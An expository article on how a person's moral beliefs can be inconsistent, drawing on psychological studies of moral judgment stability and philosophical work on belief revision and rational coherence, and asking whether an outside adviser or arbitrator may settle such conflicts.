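# Inconsistent moral beliefs within one person, and whether an outside authority may settle them

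## What inconsistent moral beliefs are

A person's moral beliefs are inconsistent when they cannot all be true. People often don't notice such conflicts in their own beliefs. Someone might accept a general rule and also a judgment about a particular case that contradicts it, or condemn one practice and excuse another without being able to name a difference that matters. Psychologists study how common these conflicts are and what people do about them. Moral philosophers have mostly asked how a person should resolve them, usually assuming that she will do so herself. But she could in principle take them to an outside authority, as people take disputes with one another to judges, arbitrators and clergy.

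### Seven beliefs about animals

Suppose a person accepts all seven sentences below. To avoid disputes about fact, suppose also that the farming mentioned in the sentences makes the animals suffer, and that buying its products counts as making them suffer.

- s1: It is wrong to make animals suffer for human enjoyment, the taste of food included.
- s2: There is nothing wrong with making animals suffer for food, but it is wrong to do so for sport.
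- s3: Farming caged foxes for fashion fur is wrong.
- s4: Buying eggs from caged hens for their taste is wrong.
- s5: Bullfighting is wrong.
- s6: Buying factory-farmed pork for its taste is permissible.
- s7: Making animals suffer to feed someone who would otherwise go hungry is permissible.

None of these beliefs is eccentric. In a 2021 YouGov poll, 93% of respondents thought it unacceptable to keep foxes in small wire cages for their whole lives, a view close to s3 (reviewed in Halliday and McCulloch, 2022, *Beliefs and Attitudes of British Residents about the Welfare of Fur-Farmed Species*). Even a determined opponent of meat-eating can accept something like s7. In *The Immorality of Eating Meat*, the philosopher Mylan Engel (2000) addresses his argument to people who have plenty of other food, and excludes those who must eat meat to survive.

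A person's commitments are the moral propositions she accepts at a given time. Of these seven, s1, s2 and s7 are general and the others concern particular practices. A general commitment such as s1 does not outrank a particular one such as s4 merely because it is general. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* explains, the political philosopher John Rawls held that people have considered judgments at every level, from the single case to the first principle. Considered judgments are those people make with confidence and in conditions that favour judging well.

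### Contradiction

Commitments s2 and s4 contradict each other. Eggs are food, and by stipulation, anyone who buys eggs from caged hens makes hens suffer for food. So s2 implies that there is nothing wrong with buying those eggs, which is the negation of s4.

The same kind of reasoning shows two more contradictions, between s1 and s2 and between s1 and s6. Each of the three pairs is an inconsistent set, meaning a set of beliefs that cannot all be true together, and giving up either belief in a pair makes that pair consistent. Giving up one belief may not, however, make all seven sentences consistent. If the person drops only s4, for example, s1 still contradicts both s2 and s6. She has to resolve all three contradictions, and there is more than one way to do so.

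Here s2 is meant literally, so it covers any food, whatever the reason for eating it, and allows no exceptions. The contradiction with s4 depends on this reading. If by "food" she meant only the food people need, s2 would be closer to s7 and would not cover eggs that she buys for their taste. If she meant that making animals suffer for food is usually all right, caged hens could be an exception. Either reading removes the contradiction without any change of mind. Probably many apparent contradictions end this way, when someone says more exactly what she thought all along.

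### Like cases

By contrast, s4 and s6 could both be true as far as logic goes, since one concerns hens and eggs and the other pigs and pork. They conflict only if the person also believes that the two purchases do not differ in any morally relevant way. Given the principle that like cases should be judged alike, a person who holds all three beliefs must give up one of them to be consistent.

Differences between two cases are easy to find, but it is harder to find one that justifies different verdicts. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, give an example: one promise ought to be broken because keeping it would do great harm, while another ought to be kept because keeping it hurts no one. The person who condemns buying eggs but allows buying pork could point out that eggs, unlike pork, do not require the animal's death. That difference looks relevant,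 but it makes pork the more doubtful purchase, so it does not support the person's verdicts.

Like-case inconsistency is judging two cases differently while accepting no morally relevant difference between them. The definition depends on what the person accepts because people disagree about which differences are relevant. Halliday and McCulloch asked 326 British residents whether they agreed that there is no moral difference between farming pigs and chickens for meat and farming mink and foxes for fur. About 36% agreed and 52% disagreed. The respondents reached the questionnaire through social media and 84% were women, so the split doesn't measure British opinion, but it does show that people dispute whether the two cases are alike. A respondent can hold both s3 and s6 and be consistent by her own standards if she sees a moral difference between fur and meat, but not if she sees none.

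In the largest of the three studies in *Fallible but improvable* (2026), participants used a six-point scale to rate pairs of scenarios that the researchers assumed were morally equivalent. In the first round, 62% of the paired answers differed. Some participants clearly shared the researchers' assumption, since they recognised their own answers as inconsistent. But if a participant rated two scenarios differently because they saw a relevant difference between them, those answers would also have counted toward the 62%.

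### Three neighbouring troubles

Suppose the person accepts s6 this week and rejects it next week, having learned nothing new and thought of no new argument. She never holds an inconsistent set, because at neither time do her commitments include both s6 and its denial. Instead, she is unstable, meaning that she judges the same case differently at different times with no new reason. Someone who changes her mind for a reason is not unstable in this sense. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong give the example of a person who calls capital punishment immoral one day and not immoral the next. They contrast her with a diner who orders pasta one day and pizza the next, which nobody minds. Incompatible judgments about the same act in the same circumstances cannot both be correct, and no difference between cases can excuse them, because there is only one case. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong compare the unstable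 person to two equally competent people who disagree. Without some independent sign of which judgment was made in better conditions, neither deserves much trust.

A conflict of duties does not require inconsistent beliefs. Suppose the person believes she ought to feed a hungry neighbour and ought not to make animals suffer, but the only food she can get is eggs from caged hens. (This sets aside s7, which would let her buy them.) She cannot do everything she ought to do, which is painful, but her beliefs may all be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* explains that the contradictory of "she ought to do A" is "it is not the case that she ought to do A", which a conflicting duty does not imply. The philosopher Ruth Marcus proposed that a set of rules is consistent if there is some possible world in which people can obey all of them in every circumstance that arises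 there. The neighbour's case passes this test because there could be a world in which lentils are always available, but having lentils available would not make s2 and s4 consistent.

The belief that one's duties conflict is inconsistent only when combined with other, fairly theoretical beliefs about duty itself. Let A be feeding the neighbour and B be sparing the hens, and write O for "she ought to". The person accepts OA and OB, and in her circumstances doing B means not doing A. Now add the principle that if one act necessarily brings another with it, a duty to do the first is also a duty to do the second. From OB it follows that O(not-A). Add also the principle that no act is both obligatory and forbidden, and OA implies not-O(not-A), which is a contradiction. A contradiction also follows from two different principles, that "ought" implies "can" and that a duty to do A and a duty to do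 B make up a duty to do both. Then she ought to do A and B together, but since she cannot, it is not the case that she ought to. Philosophers who believe in genuine moral dilemmas reject at least one principle from each pair, and some use dilemmas to argue against demanding consistency in the first place.

A person who accepts s4 and buys the caged eggs anyway fails to act on her beliefs, but the beliefs themselves may be consistent. Psychologists often use one name for this failure and for conflict between beliefs. In *Moral inconsistency*, Effron and Helgason (2023) cover behaviour that varies across time and situations, inconsistent judgments of other people's behaviour, and the failure to practise what one preaches, and they ask a separate question about each. Only the judgments are inconsistent in the sense used here.

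Conduct that conflicts with a person's moral beliefs can also involve inconsistent beliefs, though, because people have beliefs about themselves as well as about right and wrong. Engel, in *Why You Are Committed to the Immorality of Eating Meat*, attributes to each of his readers the ordinary belief that they are the sort of person who would certainly help to reduce the pain in the world if it took very little effort. Someone who believes this of herself has inconsistent beliefs if she also believes that she could easily avoid caged eggs, that avoiding them would reduce suffering, and that she keeps buying them. Conduct can also change belief. Herbert, in *The Meat Paradox*, describes experiments in which volunteers who ate beef, or merely expected to, saw animals as less deserving of concern than volunteers who were given nuts did. A buyer of caged eggs who comes to doubt that hens feel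 much has made her beliefs fit her conduct without having to ask whether s4 is true.

### Something must go, but what?

At least one of s2 and s4 is false, so a person who wants consistent beliefs must give one up, but she can't decide which by logic alone. Gärdenfors (1992), in *Belief Revision*, illustrates the difficulty with a database that holds four statements: all European swans are white, the bird in the trap is a swan, the bird comes from Sweden, and Sweden is part of Europe. Together they imply that the bird is white, but it turns out to be black. At least one of the four statements has to go, and there is no purely logical reason for choosing one over another. Someone who drops the claim that all European swans are white must still decide how much of it to keep, for instance that all of them are white except the one in the trap. Someone who holds s2 could similarly revise it to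 say that there is nothing wrong with making animals suffer for food unless the food is eggs from caged hens. That is consistent with s4. Most people would call it a patch, but explaining what is wrong with a patch requires some standard besides consistency.

The moral case is harder than the swan case in one respect. The bird's colour is new information, and the formal theory that Gärdenfors sets out requires keeping the new sentence and removing something from the older beliefs. In the moral case, the person already held both s2 and s4, and neither has the standing of an observation.

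The philosopher Gilbert Harman (1984), in *Logic and Reasoning*, gives the general reason for all this. Laws of logic concern which propositions follow from which, and they are not instructions for changing one's mind. Someone who believes p, and believes that if p then q, may do better to abandon one of those beliefs than to accept q, should q turn out to be absurd. (Harman also thinks it sometimes reasonable to leave a contradiction standing for a while, which is a further question.)

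Engel argues that about fifteen beliefs his readers already hold, along with facts about farming, entail that eating meat is wrong. He then imagines a reader who asks why she should not drop one of the fifteen instead. He replies first that the beliefs are her own and firmly held, so it is not clear that she could stop believing them. Second, different selections from the fifteen lead to the same conclusion, so dropping one will not avoid it. Third, a person who cares about truth gives up whatever she thinks is most likely to be false, and changes as few of her other beliefs as possible. These are sensible considerations, but they concern firmness, number and likelihood rather than logic. Gärdenfors lists similar factors, such as losing as little information as possible or keeping the beliefs that are more important or more "entrenched". Two people could hold the same seven sentences and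 differ over which are entrenched. A reader who is surer of s6 than of anything that conflicts with it might apply Engel's test honestly and continue to eat pork.

### What an outsider can do

Because logic leaves the choice open, someone else could take part in it, such as a friend, a priest, an ethics committee, or perhaps a computer system. This outsider might do any of four things, which differ in how much of the choice they leave to the person.

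The least intrusive option is to point out the conflict. An outsider who says "You accept s2 and s4, and eggs are food" takes no side on which should go. This can help, because people may miss their own inconsistencies. *Do people better recognize inconsistencies in others' moral judgments than their own?* (Luptakova, Galizzi and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments, with samples representative of the UK population, in which people were more likely to recognise an inconsistency in someone else's judgments than in their own. According to a university notice, LSE's *New paper by Alex Voorhoeve and colleagues in Psychological and Behavioural Science* (2025), the researchers take this as a reason to ask others to scrutinise our moral views. Like cases need some care, because an outsider who tells the person that s4 and s6 are inconsistent has already decided that hens and pigs are alike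 in the relevant respects. Asking her what the difference is avoids deciding this for her.

An outsider can also supply facts, such as how the hens live or what else there is to eat. In cases without the example's stipulations, facts can remove a conflict. If the hens on a certain farm turn out not to suffer, s2 has no bearing on buying their eggs. But when everyone agrees on the facts, as the example stipulates, more facts of the same sort will not settle the choice between s2 and s4. Which facts the outsider presents can still influence that choice. Engel, for example, describes debeaking and slaughter both to inform the reader and to move her.

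An adviser goes further and offers considerations or an opinion, then leaves the person to decide. However insistently Engel writes, he is an adviser to his readers, because they can weigh his arguments and reject them. An adviser can even say bluntly, "I would give up s2," as long as the person treats that opinion as one more thing to consider.

An arbitrator is an outside source whose verdict a person treats as settling which of her inconsistent beliefs to give up. An adviser might give the same verdict, "give up s2", but she would weigh the advice with her other reasons. She accepts an arbitrator's verdict without weighing it, even if she doesn't find it persuasive. Parties to a commercial dispute similarly agree beforehand to abide by an award, whatever they privately think of it. A ruling on someone's moral beliefs asks for more, because it requires her to change what she privately thinks.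 It is uncertain whether a person can stop believing s2 on another's word and, if she can, whether what she then believes is still her own moral view. However, she has to resolve the inconsistency somehow, logic does not determine which belief she should give up, and her own weighing may be no more reliable than someone else's. The question is therefore when, if ever, an outsider may legitimately arbitrate.

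## How stable and consistent people's moral judgments are

A person who settles her own inconsistencies relies on her moral judgment, so it matters how stable that judgment is. Psychologists have tested this in several ways and reached different conclusions, partly because no single study design can detect every kind of inconsistency.

| What researchers do | What this can detect | What it cannot show |
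|---|---|---|
| Ask the same people about the same cases on different days | Instability | Whether one day's judgments fit together |
| Give different groups the same cases in a different order or wording | The influence of something that seems morally irrelevant | Which individuals would have judged differently |
| Secretly reverse a person's answers and ask her to explain them | Whether she notices, and whether she defends the opposite view | Whether she goes on holding the opposite view |
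| Ask for many trade-offs between the same two goods | Whether one ranking of outcomes could lie behind all her answers | Whether she would answer the same way next week |

None of these studies directly tests for an inconsistent set such as s2 and s4. Inconsistency between judgments of like cases is also hard to measure, because researchers usually assume that two cases are alike without asking the participants.

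### The same dilemma a week later

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong gave 288 people, nearly all of them British, six sacrificial dilemmas, stories in which someone can save several people by causing another person's death. In the best known, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and the only way to save them is to divert it onto a track where it will kill one. Participants rated each act from 1 ("definitely should do it") to 7 ("definitely should not do it"), then rated the same acts again six to eight days later. The researchers changed the characters' names the second time so that participants would be less likely to remember their first answers.

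On average, 49% of the ratings changed and 14% crossed the midpoint, meaning that the participant switched from favouring the act to opposing it, or the reverse. These reversals averaged 3.6 points on the seven-point scale, so most can't have come from people whose ratings stayed close to the midpoint. The reversal rate ranged from 8% for a dilemma labelled "Transplant" to 20% for one labelled "Gas". Just over half of the participants reversed at least one of their six verdicts, but only about 5% reversed three or more.

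The average correlation between first and second ratings was 0.66, where 1 would mean that the first ratings predicted the second perfectly. Helzer, Fleeson and colleagues (2017), in *Once a Utilitarian, Consistently a Utilitarian?*, had earlier reported the same figure for 122 adults but concluded, much more optimistically, that moral judgment is strongly consistent. The two figures measure slightly different things. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong correlated the ratings for each dilemma and averaged the correlations, while Helzer and colleagues averaged each person's yes-or-no answers to five dilemmas and then correlated the averages. In two further studies, with 130 and 327 adults, Helzer and colleagues collected 32 judgments from each person across eight contexts known to affect such answers. People who were more willing than others to sacrifice one person to save many in some contexts were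 also more willing in the rest.

Both findings can be true. Someone may be reliably more willing than her neighbours to sacrifice one person for five and still change her mind about the trolley from one week to the next, because averaging her answers cancels out many of the changes. But a stable average is of little help to someone who has to give up either s2 or s4, because she needs a verdict on those two beliefs.

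Some of the participants may have changed their minds for good reasons. To check this, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong brought 241 of the participants back for a third session after another week. They argued that a change made for a reason should usually last. But the odds of crossing the midpoint were about five times as high for ratings that had already crossed it once, and they concluded that the changes did not generally persist. That seems right for changes of any size, since a rough calculation from their figures suggests that somewhat more than half of the ratings that had moved once moved again. It is less clear for reversals. Only 12% of all ratings crossed the midpoint between the second and third sessions, so even with odds five times as high, a rating that had already crossed had roughly a one in three chance of crossing again, and most people who reversed a verdict probably did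 not reverse it again the following week.

The other evidence is also mixed, but it suggests that reasoning explains few of the reversals. About 16% of participants said that thinking about the dilemmas or discussing them had changed their mind about at least one, and these people accounted for fewer than a fifth of the reversals. Scores on tests of open-mindedness and reflectiveness hardly predicted who would change. But people are often wrong about why they changed their minds, so self-reports may miss some of the reasons.

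In a newer and larger study with a more realistic choice, *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. Participants saw eight facts about each patient, such as years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. They made 60 choices in each of up to five sessions, over as much as two weeks. Six of the comparisons appeared twice in every session, with the facts in a different order each time and the patients sometimes swapped from left to right. The researchers analysed the answers of the 404 people who passed the attention checks and completed at least three sessions.

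These participants departed from their usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the comparison. They were most consistent when seven of the eight facts favoured the same patient and less consistent when the facts were more evenly divided. A person's usual answer is whichever patient they chose more often, so even someone who tossed a coin every time would depart from it only about 35% of the time. On the harder comparisons, some people's answers were therefore closer to a coin toss than to a fixed view.

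Keswani and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to each person's choices in each session, and found that the models for the same person differed more as more time passed between sessions. Some participants seemed to simplify their approach and take fewer facts into account, while others changed in ways that looked random. Those who simplified might have decided on reflection that some facts, such as drinking habits, should not matter, or they might have been bored. It is impossible to tell which from their choices alone.

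### Order and wording

In a well-known variant of the trolley case, the only way to save the five is to push a man into the trolley's path. Philosophers call the original case Switch and the variant Push. Most people condemn pushing the man, but their judgment of diverting the trolley depends partly on which case they read first. After condemning Push, many people rate Switch about as badly. People who read Switch first tend to accept it and still condemn Push.

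Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, compared professional philosophers with two other groups and found that the order in which moral cases were presented affected judgments by a similar amount in all three. This was awkward for philosophers, who often test moral theories against their judgments about such cases. One reply was that philosophers might do better if they specialised in the topic, already had a settled view, or took more time. Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested these suggestions in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (2015), with 497 people who held graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 who held them in other subjects.

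Participants rated each act from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad), with 4 as neutral. Switch averaged 3.2 when it came first, which is mildly good, and 4.2 when it came second, which is very slightly bad. Ratings of Push changed much less. As a result, 24% of people rated the two cases the same when Switch came first, compared with 45% when Push came first. No participant saw both orders, so the experiment did not directly show that any one person was inconsistent. But the order was random, so the gap of 21 percentage points implies that at least a fifth of these people would have treated the pair differently if they had read it in the other order. This may be partly because people try to treat like cases alike and base their second verdict on their first.

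The order effects were about as large among philosophers as among the others, and no smaller among those who specialised in ethics, knew the trolley problem well or said they already had a stable opinion about it. Encouraging reflection did not reduce the effects either. Half of the participants were told to think about arguments on both sides and about different versions of each case, and had to wait 15 seconds before answering. They took about twice as long as the rest and were just as sensitive to order. However, 15 seconds is a short time to reflect, and the experiment did not test longer reflection, such as a week. *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a guest post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, reports that later studies have confirmed that order affects philosophers' judgments.

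Wording had an even larger effect. In one scenario, a disease is expected to kill 800 people, and participants chose between saving 200 for certain and a one-in-four chance of saving everyone. When the options described how many people would "die", 79% of the philosophers preferred the gamble, compared with 32% when the same options described how many would "be saved". One defence of these answers is that people may take "200 will be saved" to mean at least 200, which would make the certain option better than saving exactly 200. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that the wording should then have had the same effect in a second scenario, where people saw the opposite wording. Instead, people's second answers moved towards their first.

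Order may also affect the principles people accept, but this is much less well established than its effect on verdicts about particular cases. The usual defence of treating Switch and Push differently is the doctrine of double effect, which holds that harming someone as a means to a good end is worse than harming them as a foreseen side effect. In the 2012 experiment, 62% of the philosophers who read Switch first later endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46% of those who read Push first (Schwitzgebel, *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement*, 2012). When a second pair of cases favoured the same answer as the first, the figures were 70% and 28%. Schwitzgebel suggested that many philosophers were choosing principles to justify verdicts they had reached for other reasons. In 2015 the effect disappeared, with 59% endorsing the doctrine after reading Switch first and 62% after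 reading it second. However, the later experiment differed in several ways, and only 66 of its philosophers took part under conditions close to the original, too few to test the earlier result properly.

An outsider who puts moral cases to a person has to choose their order and wording, and those choices may influence which belief the person gives up, even if the outsider offers no opinion. An arbitrator with a doctorate in ethics would also be susceptible to the effects of order and wording.

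### Defending the opposite view

In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) used a conjuring trick to test whether people would notice if their own moral opinions were reversed. They stopped 160 people in a Swedish park and handed each a two-page questionnaire on a clipboard. Participants rated their agreement with 12 statements from 1 to 9. Half were given general principles, and the rest were given topical issues, such as whether the government should be allowed to monitor e-mail on a large scale to combat crime and terrorism.

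The trick used a slip of paper, lightly glued to the first page, with some of the statements printed on it. The page underneath had the same statements with their meaning reversed, so that "forbidden" became "permitted", for example. After rating the statements, the participant folded the page over the back of the clipboard, where a patch of stronger glue pulled off the slip, and filled in the second page. When she turned back to the first page, her ratings were now beside the reversed statements. The experimenter then asked her to read three statements aloud, two of them reversed, and explain her ratings. To prevent misunderstanding, the experimenter restated each position ("so you do agree that...?") before the participant explained it.

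Participants corrected 44% of the reversals involving principles and 50% of those involving topical issues, counting cases where they said only afterwards that something had seemed wrong. Overall, 69% of participants accepted at least one reversal. Three raters read transcripts of the explanations without knowing the original answers, and all three agreed that 53% of participants had argued for the opposite of their original view at least once. This is almost the reverse of what psychologists call moral dumbfounding, in which people stick to a verdict after they have run out of reasons for it.

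People who missed a reversal did have an opinion on the issue, at least by their own ratings. The researchers left out neutral answers, since reversing them changes nothing, and the missed reversals moved people's positions by 4.4 points on average. People were more likely to notice a reversal when they had expressed a strong opinion, but they still missed nearly a third of the reversals of the most extreme ratings. Participants who described their moral opinions in general as strong were no better at noticing reversals than others. Politically active people were better at noticing reversals on topical issues than on abstract principles.

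Hall and colleagues resist the conclusion that people who don't notice their answers have been reversed had no real opinion, because it would imply that half of the Swedish public had no views on the main moral controversies of the day. They are equally reluctant to call rating scales meaningless. Some of the results have a more ordinary explanation. The participants saw what looked like their own answers in their own handwriting, and it is not unreasonable to trust such a record over one's memory of a questionnaire. Misreading can't explain much of what followed, because they read the statements aloud and then heard the experimenter repeat them. Still, people can argue for a position without believing it, and the experimenters explained the trick too soon to show whether the new opinion would last. At the least, an adviser or arbitrator who begins by telling a person what she believes cannot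 count on her to correct the mistakes.

### Orderly trade-offs

The best evidence that moral judgments are orderly comes from a study that let people compromise. In *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent* (2022), Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues describe a war that country A is certain to win. If A fights only with conventional weapons, six million soldiers will die. If it bombs cities until four million civilians are dead, the enemy will surrender at once and almost no soldiers will die. A can also bomb less, with each civilian death saving one and a half soldiers. Participants said what they felt was morally right in 21 scenarios, which differed in the number of soldiers at risk and in how many soldiers each civilian death would save.

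A total of 1,745 American adults answered all 21 scenarios twice, once in each of two frames. In one frame, the soldiers were conscripts and the civilians had opposed the war. In the other, either the soldiers had volunteered or the civilians had supported the war.

To measure consistency, the researchers borrowed a test from economics called the generalized axiom of revealed preference. It treats each choice as evidence of how a person ranks the available outcomes, and checks whether a single ranking could fit all her choices. Suppose a participant refuses to bomb anyone when killing two million civilians would save seven million soldiers, but in the scenario described above she chooses to kill all four million civilians to save six million soldiers. Her first choice implies that she ranks sparing two million civilians above saving seven million soldiers, and therefore above saving six million.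 In the second scenario, she could have spared two million civilians and still saved three million soldiers, so her choice implies that she ranks saving six million soldiers above sparing two million civilians alone. No single ranking allows both, provided that saving more lives is better when nobody else is worse off. She refused to kill civilians when each death would save three and a half soldiers, but agreed to it when each would save only one and a half.

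With 21 scenarios, a person can violate the axiom up to 152 times, and simulated participants who answered at random did so a median of 61 times. Among real participants, in the frame where nobody had chosen the war, 71% never violated the axiom and 94% did so seven times or fewer. Some of this consistency was automatic, because about a fifth of all participants gave the same extreme answer every time (always sparing the civilians or always saving the soldiers), which cannot violate the axiom. But 71% of participants chose a compromise at least once, and most of them never violated the axiom either.

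Guzmán and colleagues infer that the mind has an unconscious system that weighs competing moral values and picks the outcome that seems most right. They argue that conscious reasoning could not have produced the compromises, because a person would have had to keep track of hundreds of comparisons. This argument is weaker than the data, because someone who simply decided to spare half of the civilians every time would also satisfy the axiom, apart from rounding, without keeping track of anything. That rule can't explain all the answers, since people on average saved a larger share of the soldiers when each civilian death saved more of them. However they made their choices, most participants traded off lives in a way that a single ranking could explain.

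Still, about 78% of participants changed at least some of their judgments between frames, when the facts about consent changed. On a scale where 0.5 means that civilians and soldiers count equally, the average answers gave civilian lives an estimated weight of 0.61 when neither group had chosen the war, 0.80 when the soldiers had volunteered, and 0.49 when the civilians had supported it. A person can therefore be consistent within each frame while using a different ranking in each. She is also consistent overall if she thinks that people who choose a war have less claim to protection from it, because she then sees a morally relevant difference between the cases. The disease scenario has no such difference, since "200 will be saved" and "600 will die" describe the same result.

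Guzmán and colleagues' findings are compatible with the others. Their session took about 15 minutes, so a participant could have used one ranking throughout and a different one a week later.

### Why judgments vary

Some of the variation is surely measurement error. People misread questions, click the wrong button or don't take imaginary deaths seriously, and researchers know little about how much this matters. *To kill or not to kill*, a systematic review of ways to measure moral decisions, reports that no studies have tested one widely discussed method of scoring dilemmas over time. But random error should not push answers in a particular direction, and question order and wording do. Random error should also affect easy cases about as much as hard ones, but the kidney choices were much less stable when they were hard. The 6% rate for the easiest comparison is perhaps a fair guess at how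 often people make such mistakes.

Another possibility is that people often have no settled belief and work out a judgment when someone asks for it. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), an interview study about kidney allocation, four participants changed their minds while reasoning about whether a fact about the patients mattered. Two of them changed their minds about whether having dependents should count when the interviewer asked for their reasons. Others had no clear strategy or wanted more information before deciding. A lack of settled beliefs would also explain why so many of the people in the Swedish park could argue for either side. It can't be true of every moral judgment, though, since 46% of Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's participants did not reverse a single verdict between the first two sessions.

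People may also have stable values but weigh them differently in different contexts, as they did when soldiers had volunteered. Bartels (2008) found that people judge more by moral rules when the context draws attention to broken rules than when it draws attention to costs and benefits. If the context brings out something relevant that a person had overlooked, her new judgment may be better than her old one. It is harder to defend judgments that change with the order of two trolley cases in this way, because everyone has read both cases by the end.

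Finally, the considerations may conflict and be nearly in balance, so that a slight change of mood or attention could change the verdict. The kidney study supports this most directly. Keswani and colleagues used each person's other choices to estimate how close a comparison was by that person's own standards, and found that answers were less stable when the comparison was closer. Conflict is probably not the whole explanation. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong compared their dilemmas with questionnaires about general moral statements, which do not force a choice between lives, and the questionnaire answers were not clearly more stable. Answers about harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity correlated at 0.68 to 0.82 over time in one study and at 0.46 to 0.75 in another. The studies used different scales and delays, so the comparison is loose, but it gives little reason to expect a general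 commitment such as s1 to be much steadier than a verdict on a particular case.

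## Whether an inconsistency has to be removed

People whose moral judgments shift from week to week, or with the order in which they are asked questions, probably hold some inconsistent moral beliefs, and most of them get by. An outsider who wants someone to resolve an inconsistency should therefore be able to say why that person needs to.

### Truth, action and fairness

The simplest reason to remove an inconsistency is that at least one of the beliefs is false. Someone who accepts both s2 (there is nothing wrong with making animals suffer for food) and s4 (buying eggs from caged hens is wrong) is mistaken about something, and if she cares about truth she has a reason to find out what. She does not yet have a reason to drop either belief. Suppose that exactly one of them is true and she tosses a coin to decide which to give up. She is as likely to give up the true belief as the false one,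 and if she does, she also loses the conflict that might have alerted her to her error. She gains from choosing only if she can choose better than chance.

Another argument is that contradictory beliefs cannot guide action. This is only partly true of s2 and s4. One implies that she may buy the eggs and the other that she must not, so she can comply with both by not buying them. But the two beliefs don't settle whether she should reproach a friend for buying them, or whether she should feel guilty about last week's omelette. Consistent beliefs can also fail to guide action, as they did for the woman who could feed her hungry neighbour only with caged eggs.

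Fairness is a better argument, at least against like-case inconsistency. The philosopher Patricia Marino, who calls a person who avoids it "case consistent", mentions a tax policy that people judge unfair when it is described in terms of exemptions and fair when it is described in terms of benefits (*What is the "Social" in "Social Coherence?"*, 2018). Anyone who pays more tax because of how somebody phrased a proposal has a grievance, whether or not coherence has any general value. The grievance is strongest when a judgment decides how someone is treated, as when a hospital allocates a kidney, and much weaker when the judgment is a private opinion about a trolley problem. But fairness does not determine which judgment should change. Someone who condemns caged eggs and excuses factory-farmed pork could treat hens and pigs alike by condemning both or by excusing both.

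### Wide and narrow scope

Many philosophers think that inconsistency is also a fault in itself, whatever the beliefs are about. They call it a failure of structural rationality, meaning that a person's attitudes do not fit together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023) gives the example of Ravi, who believes both that all taxes are illegitimate and that income taxes are legitimate. A left-liberal and an anarcho-capitalist would disagree about which belief Ravi should drop, but they can agree that he should not hold both.

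Philosophers disagree about what exactly rationality requires of someone like Ravi. Write B for "she believes" and R for "rationality requires". Taking it for granted that eggs are food, there are two ways to state a requirement against holding s2 and s4 together:

- Narrow scope: B(s2) → R(not-B(s4)). If she believes s2, then rationality requires her not to believe s4.
- Wide scope: R(B(s2) → not-B(s4)). Rationality requires that, if she believes s2, she does not believe s4.

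On the narrow reading, the "if" lies outside the requirement, so if she believes s2, she is required to give up s4. On the wide reading, which the philosopher John Broome defends, the "if" lies inside the requirement, so she can comply by giving up either belief.

The encyclopedia's main example concerns a different requirement, to intend to do what one believes one ought to do. Ava, an environmental activist, has come to believe that she ought to extinguish all human life. On the narrow reading, rationality requires her to intend to do it. If people also ought to be rational, then Ava ought to intend to end human life merely because she has adopted a crazy belief. Broome and others find this absurd and prefer the wide reading, which allows Ava to drop the belief instead. Defenders of the narrow reading reply that it is less rational to drop a belief about what one ought to do merely because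 one does not intend to do it.

That reply has little force for s2 and s4, because the person has a positive belief on each side. The narrow reading also gives a strange result here. If believing s2 requires her not to believe s4, then by the same reasoning believing s4 requires her not to believe s2, so she would have to give up both. Suspending judgment may be sensible, but it is hard to see why consistency should require it when giving up one belief would be enough. For contradictory beliefs, then, the wide reading seems right, and like logic it leaves open which belief she gives up.

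Even the wide reading may leave Ava no choice if she cannot give up one of the beliefs. Suppose she cannot stop believing that she ought to end human life. Then she can be coherent only by intending to end it. If she has a reason to be coherent, and a reason to do something is also a reason to take any step necessary for doing it, she has a reason to intend to end human life. The philosopher Michael Bratman avoids this result by holding that the reason to be coherent lapses when a person cannot change the attitudes in question. Ava's case is extreme, but Engel suggests that his readers may be unable to stop believing the premises of his argument against eating meat. If coherence mattered in itself, it would favour whichever beliefs are hardest to give up, whether or not they are true.

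### Whether there is any reason to be coherent

In *Why Be Disposed to Be Coherent?*, Niko Kolodny calls it a myth that there are requirements "of formal coherence as such", meaning requirements only that a person's beliefs and intentions fit together. He asks what reason anyone has to comply with them. People normally decide what to believe by considering the evidence, and whether a belief fits their other beliefs is not usually part of that evidence.

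Several philosophers have proposed reasons to be coherent. Christine Korsgaard holds that coherence is necessary for being an agent at all, Bratman that it is necessary for governing oneself, and others that it makes a person intelligible to other people. Each proposal has to show that coherence always serves the goal it names and that everyone always has a reason to pursue that goal. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nobody has yet shown that a proposal can do both. The person who accepts s2 and s4 certainly seems to be an agent, and her friends understand her well enough. Other philosophers say that coherence is worth having for its own sake, a view that critics call fetishistic.

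Inconsistency can still matter even if Kolodny is right. The same evidence cannot adequately support both a proposition and its negation, so someone who believes both has at least one belief that her evidence does not support. She needs to correct that belief. Dropping the better-supported one instead would make her coherent but leave her worse off.

### The preface paradox

A person can have good evidence for each of her beliefs even though they cannot all be true. In 1965 the philosopher David Makinson described an author who believes every claim in his book but admits in the preface that it surely contains mistakes. Suppose the book makes 100 independent claims, each 95% likely to be true. The chance that all of them are true is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%, so the author has good grounds for every claim and even better grounds for the preface. Some philosophers think evidence and coherence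 conflict here, while others deny that the author is irrational in any way.

In *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn*, Bennett (1974) writes that he accepts every item in his own morality but is sure that it could be improved, and he concludes that he should stay open to correction. Most people are probably in the same position about morality. Dropping the thought that they may be wrong would make their beliefs easier to reconcile, but it would be a poor response.

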